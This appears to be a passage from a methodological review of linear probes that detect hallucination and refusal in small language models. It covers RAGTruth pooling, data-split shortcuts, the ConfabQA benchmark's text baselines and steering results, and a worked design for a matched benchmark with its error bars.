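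Training data probably accounts for some of the gap. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 400. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT probe also takes 49,164 numbers per response, so it has over a hundred times as many weights as training examples. Even with 15,090 examples, Rathmayr and colleagues found that probes on the full hidden states memorised the training data and scored only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set. Either reducing the states to 512 numbers or penalising large weights more strongly fixed this.

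But too little data is unlikely to explain scores near 0.5. A probe can easily learn to recognise descriptions, and on RAGTruth's standard test split, the task alone gives an AUROC of about 0.72. Perhaps PARALLAX's sample contained no descriptions, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu list its subjects as news and question answering. If the smaller class in their sample is the hallucinated one, 31% of the sample is hallucinated, which is close to the 29% for answers and summaries in the full dataset and well below the 43% for all three tasks.

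The labels may also belong to different responses from the ones scored. Niu and colleagues labelled responses from six models released in 2023. Hussain and Kantarcioglu studied Llama-3.3-70B, which is not one of the six, and describe RAGTruth as a test in which the model writes freely. If they paired new responses from Llama with the old labels, no detector could have done much better than chance. They don't make clear which model's responses they scored, so their low results are poor evidence that hidden states contain no useful signal on RAGTruth.

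### Eighteen families in one score

Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that pooling inflates their results. Their best probe has a pooled AUROC of 0.894 but averages 0.859 over the three tasks. Responses can also be grouped into families by the model that wrote them. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its test responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8%, so a detector that recognised only which model wrote a response would score about 0.72. The best probe averages 0.857 when scored separately on each of the six models.

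Each of these averages controls for the task or the writer, but not both. Based on Niu and colleagues' counts, a detector that used only the hallucination rates of the 18 combinations of task and writer to rank responses would have an AUROC of 0.84 on the full dataset. The fairest test of a probe would therefore be its average score within the 18 combinations, which Rathmayr and colleagues don't report.

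Their results still show that the probe uses information beyond which task a response comes from. On the same 450 Llama-2-7B responses, the probe scores 0.842 and the task-only baseline scores 0.712. Even if the probe correctly ranked every pair of a description and another kind of response, it would have to rank at least 66% of the remaining pairs correctly to reach 0.842. The task gives almost no help with those pairs, since both responses come from the same task or from two tasks with nearly equal hallucination rates.

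Response length explains little of the result. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length lowers the probe's score only from 0.894 to 0.881. The probe also doesn't need training examples from the writer it is tested on. When Rathmayr and colleagues left both one writer and the test documents out of training, the average AUROC within writers fell by only 0.003.

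The observer's only input is text, so its results can't show what knowledge the writer had. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't train a probe on the writers' hidden states, so their study doesn't show whether those states would add information beyond the text.

### What each kind of split blocks

A random split of RAGTruth puts all three tasks in both the training and test data, which lets a probe learn their hallucination rates. Researchers can instead keep facts, entities, templates, families or whole datasets separate:

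| Split | Shortcut it blocks | Shortcuts it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Memorising individual examples | Paraphrases of training questions, and all the shortcuts below |
| By fact | Remembering whether the model got a particular fact right | Familiar entities, templates and families |
| By entity | Remembering which people or places the model knows about | General signs of fame, templates and families |
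| By template | Recognising an exact wording | Recognising the same relation in other words |
| By family | Learning the base rate of a particular relation or question type | Fame, answer length and other cues that families share |
| By dataset | Relying on how one dataset was made | Cues that several datasets share |

Using one of these protections doesn't automatically provide the others. Holding out a template doesn't keep a fact out of training if another template includes it, and when a family is held out, its entities may still appear in training. A researcher who wants several protections has to apply them together, which leaves less data.

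Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often random splits leave paraphrases of the same question in both the training and test data. They checked 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets, none of which had exact duplicates across the two sets. Between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training data. Most of these paraphrases differed by only one or two words. For example, a test question about who voices Max in *A Goofy Movie* used "plays" where its training version used "does".

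They then compared systems that had learned from the training questions. These are the percentages of exactly right answers on Natural Questions, a dataset of search-engine queries:

| System | All test questions | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
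| RAG, with retrieved documents | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |

BART does no better overall than copying, so its closed-book score is very weak evidence of knowledge beyond the training questions. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop from left to right, because unrepeated answers tend to be rarer and their questions may be harder. Even the system that can look up documents falls from 70.7% to 24.8%.

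A detector benefits from the same overlap. If it learns that a model got the "does" question wrong, it can predict that the model will also get the "plays" question wrong. Splitting the data by fact prevents this if researchers search for paraphrases as well as identical questions.

Splitting by entity is harder because it can apply to subjects, answers or both. Lewis and colleagues found that 58% to 72% of test answers also occurred in the training data. Removing them all would discard most of each test set, especially questions with common answers such as countries. It is more practical to split by subject and report results separately for repeated and new answers.

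Splitting by template helps find probes that depend on an exact wording. It doesn't remove base rates if "Where is ___ buried?" is in the training data and "What is the burial place of ___?" is in the test data. Holding out the whole relation removes them, but it may also remove useful information. Vicidomini found that the directions separating true from false statements differed between relations, so a probe may fail on a new relation even if it detected truth in the old ones.

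Changing how the data is split can't correct the pooled score of a detector that doesn't fit weights to labelled examples, such as ReDeEP. Most of ReDeEP's apparent success comes from comparing responses from different tasks. Researchers therefore need to score each family separately, whichever split they choose.

A detector's score on a new dataset depends on what that dataset has in common with the training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of their six datasets and tested it on the other five. Apart from HaluEval to HaluBench, which share examples, the other 29 combinations scored between 0.31 and 0.60. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, trained on RAGTruth, scored much higher on HaluEval's question-answering part, at 0.837 to 0.943. Length may have helped, since long answers are more often false in both datasets. On RAGTruth's questions, length alone has an AUROC of 0.712.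 The probes scored lower on HaluEval's summaries, at 0.643 to 0.704.

### Training on 41 datasets

If a detector trained on one dataset learns that dataset's quirks, training on many datasets should make those quirks less useful. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-2-7B in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A linear probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate there but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

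They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets. Those eight cover three other kinds of task, namely closed-book questions, summaries and sentence completion. Average accuracy rose to 69.2% with logistic regression and 70.5% with a simpler probe based on the difference between the average true and average false hidden states. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 64.8%. The simpler probe reached 77.1% for Mistral-7B and 73.9% for Llama-2-13B.

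The variety of tasks mattered much more than the amount of data. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added kinds of task, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This fits the idea that cues specific to one dataset lose their value in a varied collection.

Training on the dataset used for testing still helped the probes, but much more on some datasets than on others. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from all the test datasets, the logistic regression probe's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 90.2% on XSum, a set of news summaries, but only from 71.4% to 74.5% on TriviaQA. Dataset-specific cues therefore seem to be much stronger in the summaries than in TriviaQA's closed-book questions.

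Style could also explain the transfer to new tasks, which Liu and colleagues interpret as support for a "universal truthfulness hyperplane", a single boundary between true and false answers in the hidden states. GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for many of their datasets, including TriviaQA. If these answers share a style, a probe could learn it on the training datasets and use it on the test datasets, and adding more datasets made in the same way would strengthen the cue.

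SciQ, a science dataset, provides a partial check because its multiple-choice questions already come with wrong answers. The better probe for Llama-2-7B scored 82.6% there, only slightly higher than asking the model, which scored 81.7%. One dataset isn't enough to separate style from truth, and asking the model was also nearly as good as the probe on TriviaQA. A better test would compare the probes with a text-only classifier trained on the same 41 datasets.

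## ConfabQA: three small models tested against what the question gives away

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measures success mainly by comparing probes with a text-only classifier, which Liu and colleagues did not do. A model that doesn't know an answer can refuse to give one, or it can confabulate, which means confidently giving a wrong one. ConfabQA, a benchmark of 784 closed-book questions, tests whether a small model's hidden state predicts if the model will answer correctly, confabulate or refuse.

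Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, all trained as assistants, answered the questions. The probes use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

### Why the benchmark needs obscure older questions

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. If a benchmark contained only famous older facts and events after the cutoff, a model would get most of the older facts right and most of the later events wrong, so "correct" would mean nearly the same as "before the cutoff". A probe could then predict correctness by recognising dates, without needing the hidden state. Many ConfabQA questions come from templates that include the year, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in ___?". For about 95% of the questions, simple features of the text are enough to tell whether the question is about something before or after the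 cutoff.

Kazei therefore added a third category, obscure facts from before the cutoff, which a model might well get wrong despite their age. One asks which actor received an Oscar in 1968 for his role in *In the Heat of the Night* (Rod Steiger). The benchmark has 143 well-known older questions, 153 obscure older ones and 488 about later events, with each category spread over science, history, culture and cinema. The published counts give these accuracies (in %):

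| Model | Well-known, before cutoff | Obscure, before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.2 | 33.3 | 19.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.5 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.7 | 75.2 | 0.2 |

Qwen gets two thirds of the obscure questions wrong, as intended, but Gemma and Llama get most of them right, perhaps because some aren't very obscure. Two that Qwen misses, for example, ask for the 27th president of the United States and the chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974.

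For Llama, the cutoff still almost determines the label. A rule that predicts a correct answer to every question from before the cutoff and a wrong answer to every later one is right for 92.6% of the benchmark. Without the obscure questions, it would be right for 96.8%, so they weaken the confound only a little. For Qwen, the same rule is right 68.0% of the time, worse than always predicting a wrong answer (70.0%).

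### Four baselines and one subtraction

Kazei trains four classifiers that do not use the hidden state. The first uses weighted counts of the words and word pairs in the question. The second uses simple measurements, such as the question's length, the number of capitalised words and the year it mentions. The third adds the domain, and the fourth also adds the category, which includes the annotator's judgement of whether a fact is well known or obscure.

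The fourth baseline is strict because a text classifier can't easily work out how famous a fact is. It partly makes up for a weakness in Seo and colleagues' question-side measure, whose text encoder may store little about fame. But the category has only two levels for older facts, so it is a coarse measure of fame.

For the probe, Kazei reduces each hidden state to 16 numbers, fits a logistic regression to them, and tests it with five-fold cross-validation. Kazei repeats this at 29 places in Qwen and uses the best result. The main result is the probe's accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline, so a probe with 82.4% accuracy and a best baseline of 80.0% has a margin of 2.4 percentage points.

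Two papers that Kazei cites show how much a baseline of this kind can explain. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart. The probes were 100% accurate, but each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark. Accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the effects of source, number of answer options and response length. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a test in which models predict labels based on their own hidden states. Classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so the test didn't show that the models had special access to their own states.

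### Qwen3-1.7B: a small margin for correctness

These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B (accuracy in %, margins in points):

| What the probe predicts | Always the more common label | Best baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Right answer, older questions | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Right answer, obscure older questions | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
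| Refusal or wrong answer, all failures | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, failures after the cutoff | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

The second row shows why comparing the probe with always guessing the more common label is not enough. The probe beats that guess by 32 points, but the best baseline beats it by 29. Much of the baseline's gain comes from the question's domain. Qwen answers 77% of the older history questions correctly and 62% of those on culture, but only 29% on science and 27% on cinema. Predicting "right" for the first two domains and "wrong" for the others is 71% accurate.

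Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features, to search Qwen's hidden states for features of wrong answers. The feature that best separated wrong from right answers was about awards. It was active for 22% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. It was most active for questions about Best Picture winners in less familiar years, a prompt family with a low base rate of correct answers.

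The −2.5 margin among obscure questions amounts to only about four questions out of 153. When Kazei repeated the test on 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the margin averaged +1.0 and ranged from −2.1 to +6.9. The data are too few to show or rule out a signal of correctness among these questions.

### What the refusal probe detects

Telling refusals from wrong answers works better. All 147 of Qwen's refusals are to questions about events after the cutoff, so a detector can rule out a refusal for any question about an earlier event. The last row of the table removes that advantage by using only questions about later events. The margin grows there, so the date of the event can't explain it.

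A simpler explanation is that the probe detects the first word of the reply. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The model computes its first-token probabilities directly from the prompt's last hidden state, so that state must contain information about how the reply begins. When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the model's output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as".

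The first generated token might distinguish refusals from wrong answers better than the probe does. In a sample of 60 failures from a later experiment, all 30 refusals began with a word from a short list of typical openers, and only three of the 30 wrong answers did. At the natural mix of refusals and wrong answers after the cutoff, sorting replies by their first word would be about 94% accurate, compared with 87.0% for the probe. The sample is small, and the list was tailored to Qwen, but a first-token baseline would be a much harder test for the probe than the four text baselines.

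The later experiment tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Kazei added it to the hidden state at the last prompt token of questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. When the added vector was about as large as the hidden state, 97% of the new replies began like refusals, but only 30% were refusals. The rest went on to give an answer, such as "As of 2024, the film was directed by..." Forcing the word "As" without changing the hidden state produced refusals at a similar rate, 37%.

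Pushing refusals the other way turned 77% of them into wrong answers and very few into right ones. The same push left 93% of right answers intact. Qwen therefore doesn't seem to refuse many questions it could have answered correctly.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found something similar in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They sampled several answers to each of 4,000 PopQA questions and pushed the models towards "unknown". Refusals rose by 18 to 44 points when a model's wrong answer had varied between samples, but by only 2 to 5 points when it had mostly stayed the same. The push rarely corrected an error. A mixture of unstable and stable errors could also explain why only about a third of Qwen's wrong answers became refusals, though Kazei didn't separate the two.

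### A different grader reverses the result

Qwen3-1.7B also graded all three models' answers on ConfabQA, including its own, by comparing each with the reference answer and labelling it correct, wrong or a refusal. Some labels are questionable. It counted "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury" as a refusal but "There is no film directed by Ridley Scott that is a sequel to *Gladiator*" as wrong, although both replies deny something true. If the grader relies on the opening "As of" to recognise refusals, a probe that detects the same opening will look more accurate than it should.

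Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, regraded all of Qwen's answers with the help of web searches. The two graders agreed on 87% of them. Gemini rejected 45 answers that Qwen had marked correct, and it called 38 of the 147 refusals wrong answers. Kazei then retrained the probes and the word-count baseline on the new labels, with these margins in points:

| Grader | Refusal or wrong answer | Right answer |
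|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.9 | +9.8 |

Kazei treats this as a successful check because both margins stay positive. But under the stricter grader, the larger margin is for correctness, which undermines the main conclusion about Qwen, that its hidden state reveals refusals well and correctness hardly at all.

The margin for correctness would shrink in a full comparison, because word counts are not the strongest baseline. Under the original labels, adding the domain and category made the text baseline about 3.5 points more accurate. If the improvement were the same under Gemini's labels, the margin would still be about 6 points.

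Gemini also generated the questions and reference answers, so it isn't a fully independent grader and could repeat its own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 graded 30 of the answers and agreed with Qwen on every one, but with a sample that small, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 10%. No person has graded a sample.

### Refusals in Gemma and Llama

The three models are about equally accurate overall (30% to 32%), but they behave very differently when they fail:

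| Model | Refusals among failures after the cutoff | Best baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.2% | 67.6% | 83.9% | +16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 93.6% | 95.8% | +2.2 |

The last three columns show how well refusals can be told from wrong answers among all failures. Gemma's margin over the best baseline is more than seven times Llama's, but much of the difference arises because Llama's baseline is more accurate. Llama refuses about 500 of the 544 questions it fails, so always predicting a refusal is 92% accurate, and even a perfect probe could beat the best baseline by only 6.4 points. The probe makes 50% fewer mistakes than the best baseline for Gemma, 41% fewer for Qwen and 34% fewer for Llama. Llama's figure is the least certain because its margin is only about 12 questions, which is within the variation between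 folds.

Gemma's result is also harder to explain by the first word. In the sample from its steering experiment, only 53% of refusals began with one of the listed openers, although a list made for Gemma might cover more.

On other datasets, Llama's refusals are much harder to predict from the question. Kazei tested equal numbers of refusals and attempted answers from PopQA and TriviaQA, which aren't built around a cutoff date. The probe beat the best text baseline by 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 on TriviaQA. Its 2.2-point lead on ConfabQA is therefore due more to the benchmark than to Llama.

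*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows how much a benchmark can affect such scores. It tests five models of up to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 2B. On SelfAware, the dataset that Seo and colleagues criticised, probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, and a word-count classifier reached 0.87. On CREPE, a set of Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption, trained probes detected the false assumptions with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73, and word counts scored 0.59. The probes scored much higher on SelfAware than on CREPE, but their advantage over word counts was similar on both, at 0.10 to 0.14.

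### PopQA: similar probes, different baselines

The models differ most strikingly in how far the probe beats the best text baseline at predicting right answers on PopQA. On balanced samples of right and other answers, Kazei found an average margin of 24.9 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, the margins were 21.3 and 9.6. Kazei concludes that Llama's hidden state contains much richer information about correctness.

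Refusals complicate the comparison. Llama refuses 62.9% of the PopQA questions and Qwen 1.7%, so Llama's probe could be detecting refusals instead of errors. Kazei repeated the test without them:

| Dataset | Model | Best baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6% | 82.4% | +20.8 |
| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 79.2% | +3.3 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5% | 74.2% | +17.7 |
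| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 69.4% | +9.4 |

Llama's margins mostly remain, so its probe separates right from wrong answers. But on PopQA the two probes are almost equally accurate, and the lower baseline accounts for 14.3 points of the 17.5-point gap between their margins, although Kazei says it doesn't explain the gap. On TriviaQA, it accounts for less than half of the gap.

Llama's refusals may lower its baseline. If Llama declines the questions that look hardest, its remaining errors will be on questions that look easier, and a text classifier will have trouble finding them. Qwen attempts almost everything, including obviously obscure questions. The PopQA classifiers also had less data for Llama (204 questions) than for Qwen (710), and word counts are useful only with many examples.

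The PopQA result is good evidence that Llama's hidden state predicts errors that the question's wording doesn't, but this may not reflect knowledge of the particular fact. None of the four baselines includes popularity, even though Kazei used PopQA's popularity figures to select the questions. In Cheang and colleagues' experiments, a subject's page views alone were nearly as good as the best probe at detecting errors not based on an association. A word-count classifier can't learn how famous a name is if the name appears only once, but many of those names appear in a language model's training data. Adding popularity to the baselines would show how much of the 20.8 points it explains.

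### Is it size or training?

Llama 3.2 3B is nearly twice as large as Qwen3-1.7B, so size might explain the contrast. Kazei tested this with Qwen3-4B, which is larger than both. Qwen3-4B's margin on PopQA was 5.8 points, close to Qwen3-1.7B's 4.4 and far below Llama's 24.9. It also refused only 1.6% of the questions. Its test used almost the same number of questions as Llama's, so a shortage of data for the text classifier is unlikely to be the whole reason for Llama's large margin.

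This is good evidence that size isn't the main cause between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It fits *AbstentionBench* (2025), which found almost no change in average abstention performance when Llama 3.1 grew from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Correctness could still be easier to detect in larger models. In Wagner's results, a probe predicted right answers with an AUROC of 0.59 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the difference is only weak evidence because the test samples were small and the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. For Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC was 0.64, with an interval that includes chance level (0.5).

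Kazei suggests that Llama differs because its developers trained it to refuse. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they had the model write factual questions about pieces of its own training text and then sampled its answers. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, they generated refusals to train it on. Representing whether it has an answer would help a model trained this way. Kazei found no comparable step in the Qwen3 and Gemma reports.

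The explanation is plausible but untested. The Llama report predates Llama 3.2, and the families also differ in training text and architecture. Kazei proposes the right experiment, changing the refusal training while keeping the model family fixed.

### Does Llama's probe work on other datasets?

Kazei also trained a correctness probe on each of the three datasets and tested it, without any refitting, on the other two. Here the margin is the probe's accuracy minus that of always predicting the test set's more common label:

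| Model | Average margin, same dataset | Average margin, other datasets | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 81% |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | −54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | −14% |

Llama's probe was more accurate than always guessing the more common label in five of six transfers. Kazei takes this as evidence of a signal of correctness that doesn't depend on the content of the questions.

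That reading has two problems. The 81% doesn't subtract a text baseline, so it isn't comparable with the margins in the rest of the study. The test also counts refusals as failures, so a probe that detects refusals can do well. About half of the total gain in the five successful transfers comes from the two tested on ConfabQA, where the probes reach 94.0% and 93.8% accuracy. The cutoff-date rule gets 92.6% there, and a perfect refusal detector that treated every other answer as right would get 94.4%. To show that correctness transfers, Kazei would have to repeat the test without refusals.

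The Gemma probe's poor transfer may be partly an artefact of using accuracy as the measure. Its accuracy fell to 38.3% when it was moved from ConfabQA to PopQA, where 80.2% of the answers are failures. A probe that still ranked the answers well could score this badly if the hidden states had shifted and its cut-off no longer fitted. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it would show whether the probe still ranks the answers well.

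### Layers, reference answers and templates

Choosing the best of 29 layers favours the probe, although the baseline is also the best of four. When Kazei shuffled the labels to measure the effect of layer choice, the probe's margin over word counts averaged 0.6 points, and 95% of the shuffled runs were below about 1.3. Qwen's 2.4-point margin for correctness is therefore unlikely to come from layer selection alone, but a margin of about one point could, such as Llama's 0.9 for correctness on balanced ConfabQA samples.

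The ranges from the balanced subsamples are also too narrow to serve as confidence intervals. For Llama on PopQA, every subsample contains the same 131 right answers, and only the failures change. The margin of 24.9 points is still too large to be sampling error. With 262 questions, its standard error would be only about 4 points even if the probe and the baseline disagreed on half of them.

The reference answers are a bigger concern, because Kazei didn't check them systematically before the experiments. A later automated search covered 400 answers about events after the cutoff. It flagged 22 questions with a wrong answer or a false premise and another 43 that were ambiguous, but nobody has verified those findings either. (The benchmark has 488 such questions, so the search apparently left some out.)

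The recorded dates show that 107 of the "after cutoff" answers were already true before the stated cutoff of September 2024. This may help explain why Qwen did better on science questions about later events (42.0%) than on older ones (28.7%). Kazei attributes the difference to a handful of facts about technology companies in Qwen's later training data, but Qwen got 50 of the later science questions right.

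Random mistakes in the reference answers would mostly add noise, but mistakes that cluster in certain templates become a shortcut, as with Daniel Bernoulli's field of work in ParaRel.

The questions come from 21 templated files with up to 100 questions each. Kazei balanced the folds by label but didn't keep each file in one fold, so a probe can train on the Nobel Prize winners of some years and be tested on those of others. The automated search also found 63 groups of near-duplicate questions, so a probe can be tested on almost the same question it trained on. In the terms used for RAGTruth, this is a random split, which doesn't block template or family shortcuts.

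Kazei argues that the overlap helps the text baselines at least as much as the probe. That may be true, since word counts depend heavily on repeated wording, and it would mean the published margins are too small. But as with Seo and colleagues' results on ParaRel, a larger margin on new templates could simply mean that the text classifier transfers worse than the probe.

A grouped split can reuse the models' existing answers and only requires refitting the same classifiers with about four of the 21 files held out at a time. Kazei has not yet run it.

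## Designing a matched benchmark for one small model: a worked example

A grouped split would still leave ConfabQA's prompt families with unequal base rates. A researcher who is still choosing the questions can plan the split and balance the base rates at the same time. The benchmark below is hypothetical and uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to check.

The benchmark has ten families of facts, each about one relation, such as people's birthplaces or books' authors. Each family has 200 facts, and the researcher writes every fact in three templates: a question ("Where was ___ born?"), an unfinished sentence ("___ was born in") and an instruction ("Name the birthplace of ___"). That makes 2,000 facts and 6,000 prompts. Suppose the model never refuses and gets each fact either right in all three templates or wrong in all three. Real models are less consistent, as the question about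 Gadamer's grave showed, so a real benchmark would need a rule for mixed results, such as dropping those facts.

### Ten families before and after matching

The model's accuracy ranges from 5% in the two hardest families to 60% in the easiest:

| Accuracy | Families | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that each right one beats | Facts kept after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 20 | 380 | 190 | 40 |
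| 10% | 2 | 40 | 360 | 560 | 80 |
| 20% | 2 | 80 | 320 | 900 | 160 |
| 30% | 1 | 60 | 140 | 1,130 | 120 |
| 40% | 1 | 80 | 120 | 1,260 | 160 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,370 | 200 |
| 60% | 1 | 120 | 80 | 1,460 | 160 |
| **Total** | 10 | 500 | 1,500 | | 920 |

The fifth column describes a detector that scores each answer only by its family's accuracy, counting a tie as half a win. A right answer in the easiest family beats the 1,420 wrong answers in the other nine families and ties with the 80 in its own, for a total of 1,460 wins. Multiplying each row's number of right answers by its wins per right answer and adding the results gives 579,000 wins out of 500 × 1,500 = 750,000 pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.77, although it is 0.50 within every family, as in the earlier two-family calculation.

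To match the families, the researcher keeps every answer with the rarer label in each family and an equal random sample of the others. This leaves 10 right and 10 wrong answers in each of the two hardest families, or 20 facts out of 200. The benchmark shrinks from 2,000 facts to 920, and family identity now gives an AUROC of 0.50.

Each family has to be balanced in both the training and the test data. Keeping the overall ratio of labels equal, as Li and colleagues do in their training, validation and test sets, doesn't ensure this. Leaving out one fact at a time also breaks the balance, because removing a right answer leaves its family with slightly more wrong answers than right ones, and removing a wrong answer does the opposite. A detector that learned only the families' remaining base rates would then rank every pair backwards and score 0.

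Matching doesn't make the pooled score a good summary either. Of the 460 × 460 = 211,600 pairs in the matched set, only 30,600 (14%) are within a family. As with Vicidomini's mixed set, differences in average scores between families can give a good detector a low pooled score. A detector that ranked every within-family pair correctly but only half of the cross-family pairs would have a pooled AUROC of 0.57.

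Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses pooled AUROC as an average of the AUROC within groups and the AUROC between groups, weighted by the share of pairs of each kind. In Bulut's reconstruction of a probe that predicts from the first four tokens whether a model will solve a mathematics problem, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, but the AUROC within problems was 0.496. The matched benchmark needs the same breakdown by family.

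### What remains after holding out families and a template

The researcher now reserves three families and one template for testing. The choice of families matters a great deal, because the three smallest matched families contain 80 facts and the three largest contain 520. Taking one family at 10% accuracy, one at 20% and the one at 40% gives 280 facts, close to the average of 276 for three families. If the reserved template is the instruction, the 2,760 matched prompts divide as follows:

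| | Question and unfinished sentence | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Seven training families (640 facts)** | 1,280 prompts for training | 640 prompts with a new template but familiar facts |
| **Three held-out families (280 facts)** | 560 prompts with new families but familiar templates | 280 prompts with new families and a new template |

Only the 280 prompts in the last cell, less than 5% of the original 6,000, test a probe on new facts, new families and a new template together. If the probe does well on the 560 prompts beside them but badly on the instruction, the template is the likely cause. The 640 prompts above are less useful, since a probe could succeed on them by memorizing which facts the model got right.

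The researcher also has to set aside one or two of the seven training families for choosing a layer and other settings, since the held-out families can't be used for this. Rotating the held-out families lets every family serve as test data once, but it requires training several probes. Scores from different probes may not share a scale, which is another reason to calculate AUROC within each family and then average.

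### Counting facts and families instead of prompts

Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.70 on the 280 test facts, half of them right. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives a standard error of about 0.031, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.64 to 0.76. If the researcher tested the same facts in all three templates and treated the 840 prompts as independent, the interval would shrink from ±0.061 to ±0.035. That would be too narrow, because the extra prompts would add no new facts and the three labels for each fact would always agree.

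*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups. These add a term for pairs of results from the same group, so repeated versions of one question count as extra evidence only to the extent that their results differ. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, which has many questions about each passage.

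Facts are the right unit of analysis for a claim about these three families, but a claim about new families has to use the family as the unit, and there are only three. If their AUROC values are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the average is 0.70, but the 95% interval from a *t* distribution runs from 0.45 to 0.95. Testing all ten families in rotation, with the same spread between them, would narrow the interval to about 0.63 to 0.77, though this is slightly optimistic because the probes share training data. Narrowing it to ±0.03 would take about 45 families.

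Researchers often use a bootstrap instead, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the data with replacement and recalculates the result. To treat families as the unit, they draw whole families and keep all the facts in each. Having only three families is still a problem, because they allow just ten different samples.

The formula can also underestimate the spread for facts. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports that one detector's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on NQ-Open had a standard deviation of 5.24 points over five runs, and attributes this to a test set with only about 280 correct responses. That is twice as many as in the hypothetical test, yet the standard deviation is more than double what the formula would give.

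Mittal and Mittal had far fewer correct answers in *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026). They tested four detectors on 200 TriviaQA questions with two 3-billion-parameter models compressed to 4 bits per weight. Llama-3.2-3B answered 12 questions correctly and Qwen2.5-3B answered 5, so matching would have left 24 and 10 questions. The AUROC intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide.

Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking of detectors "actively inverts" between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But four of the 24 possible orders of four detectors would give a correlation at least this negative, so the result would occur by chance one time in six. The 6% accuracy is also suspiciously low, since Fan and colleagues measured 57.84% for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA. Compression is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so strict grading or badly formatted answers may be partly responsible.

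### A lead of 0.033 on 135 physics problems

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) give a real example of this kind of uncertainty in *Confidence Without Cause*, although they study physics problems instead of closed-book facts. Each of their "families" is one problem in four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of a laboratory, so a family corresponds to a single fact in several wordings. They label a family "sensitive" if changing the detail lowers the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.5, which divides its probability by at least 1.65.

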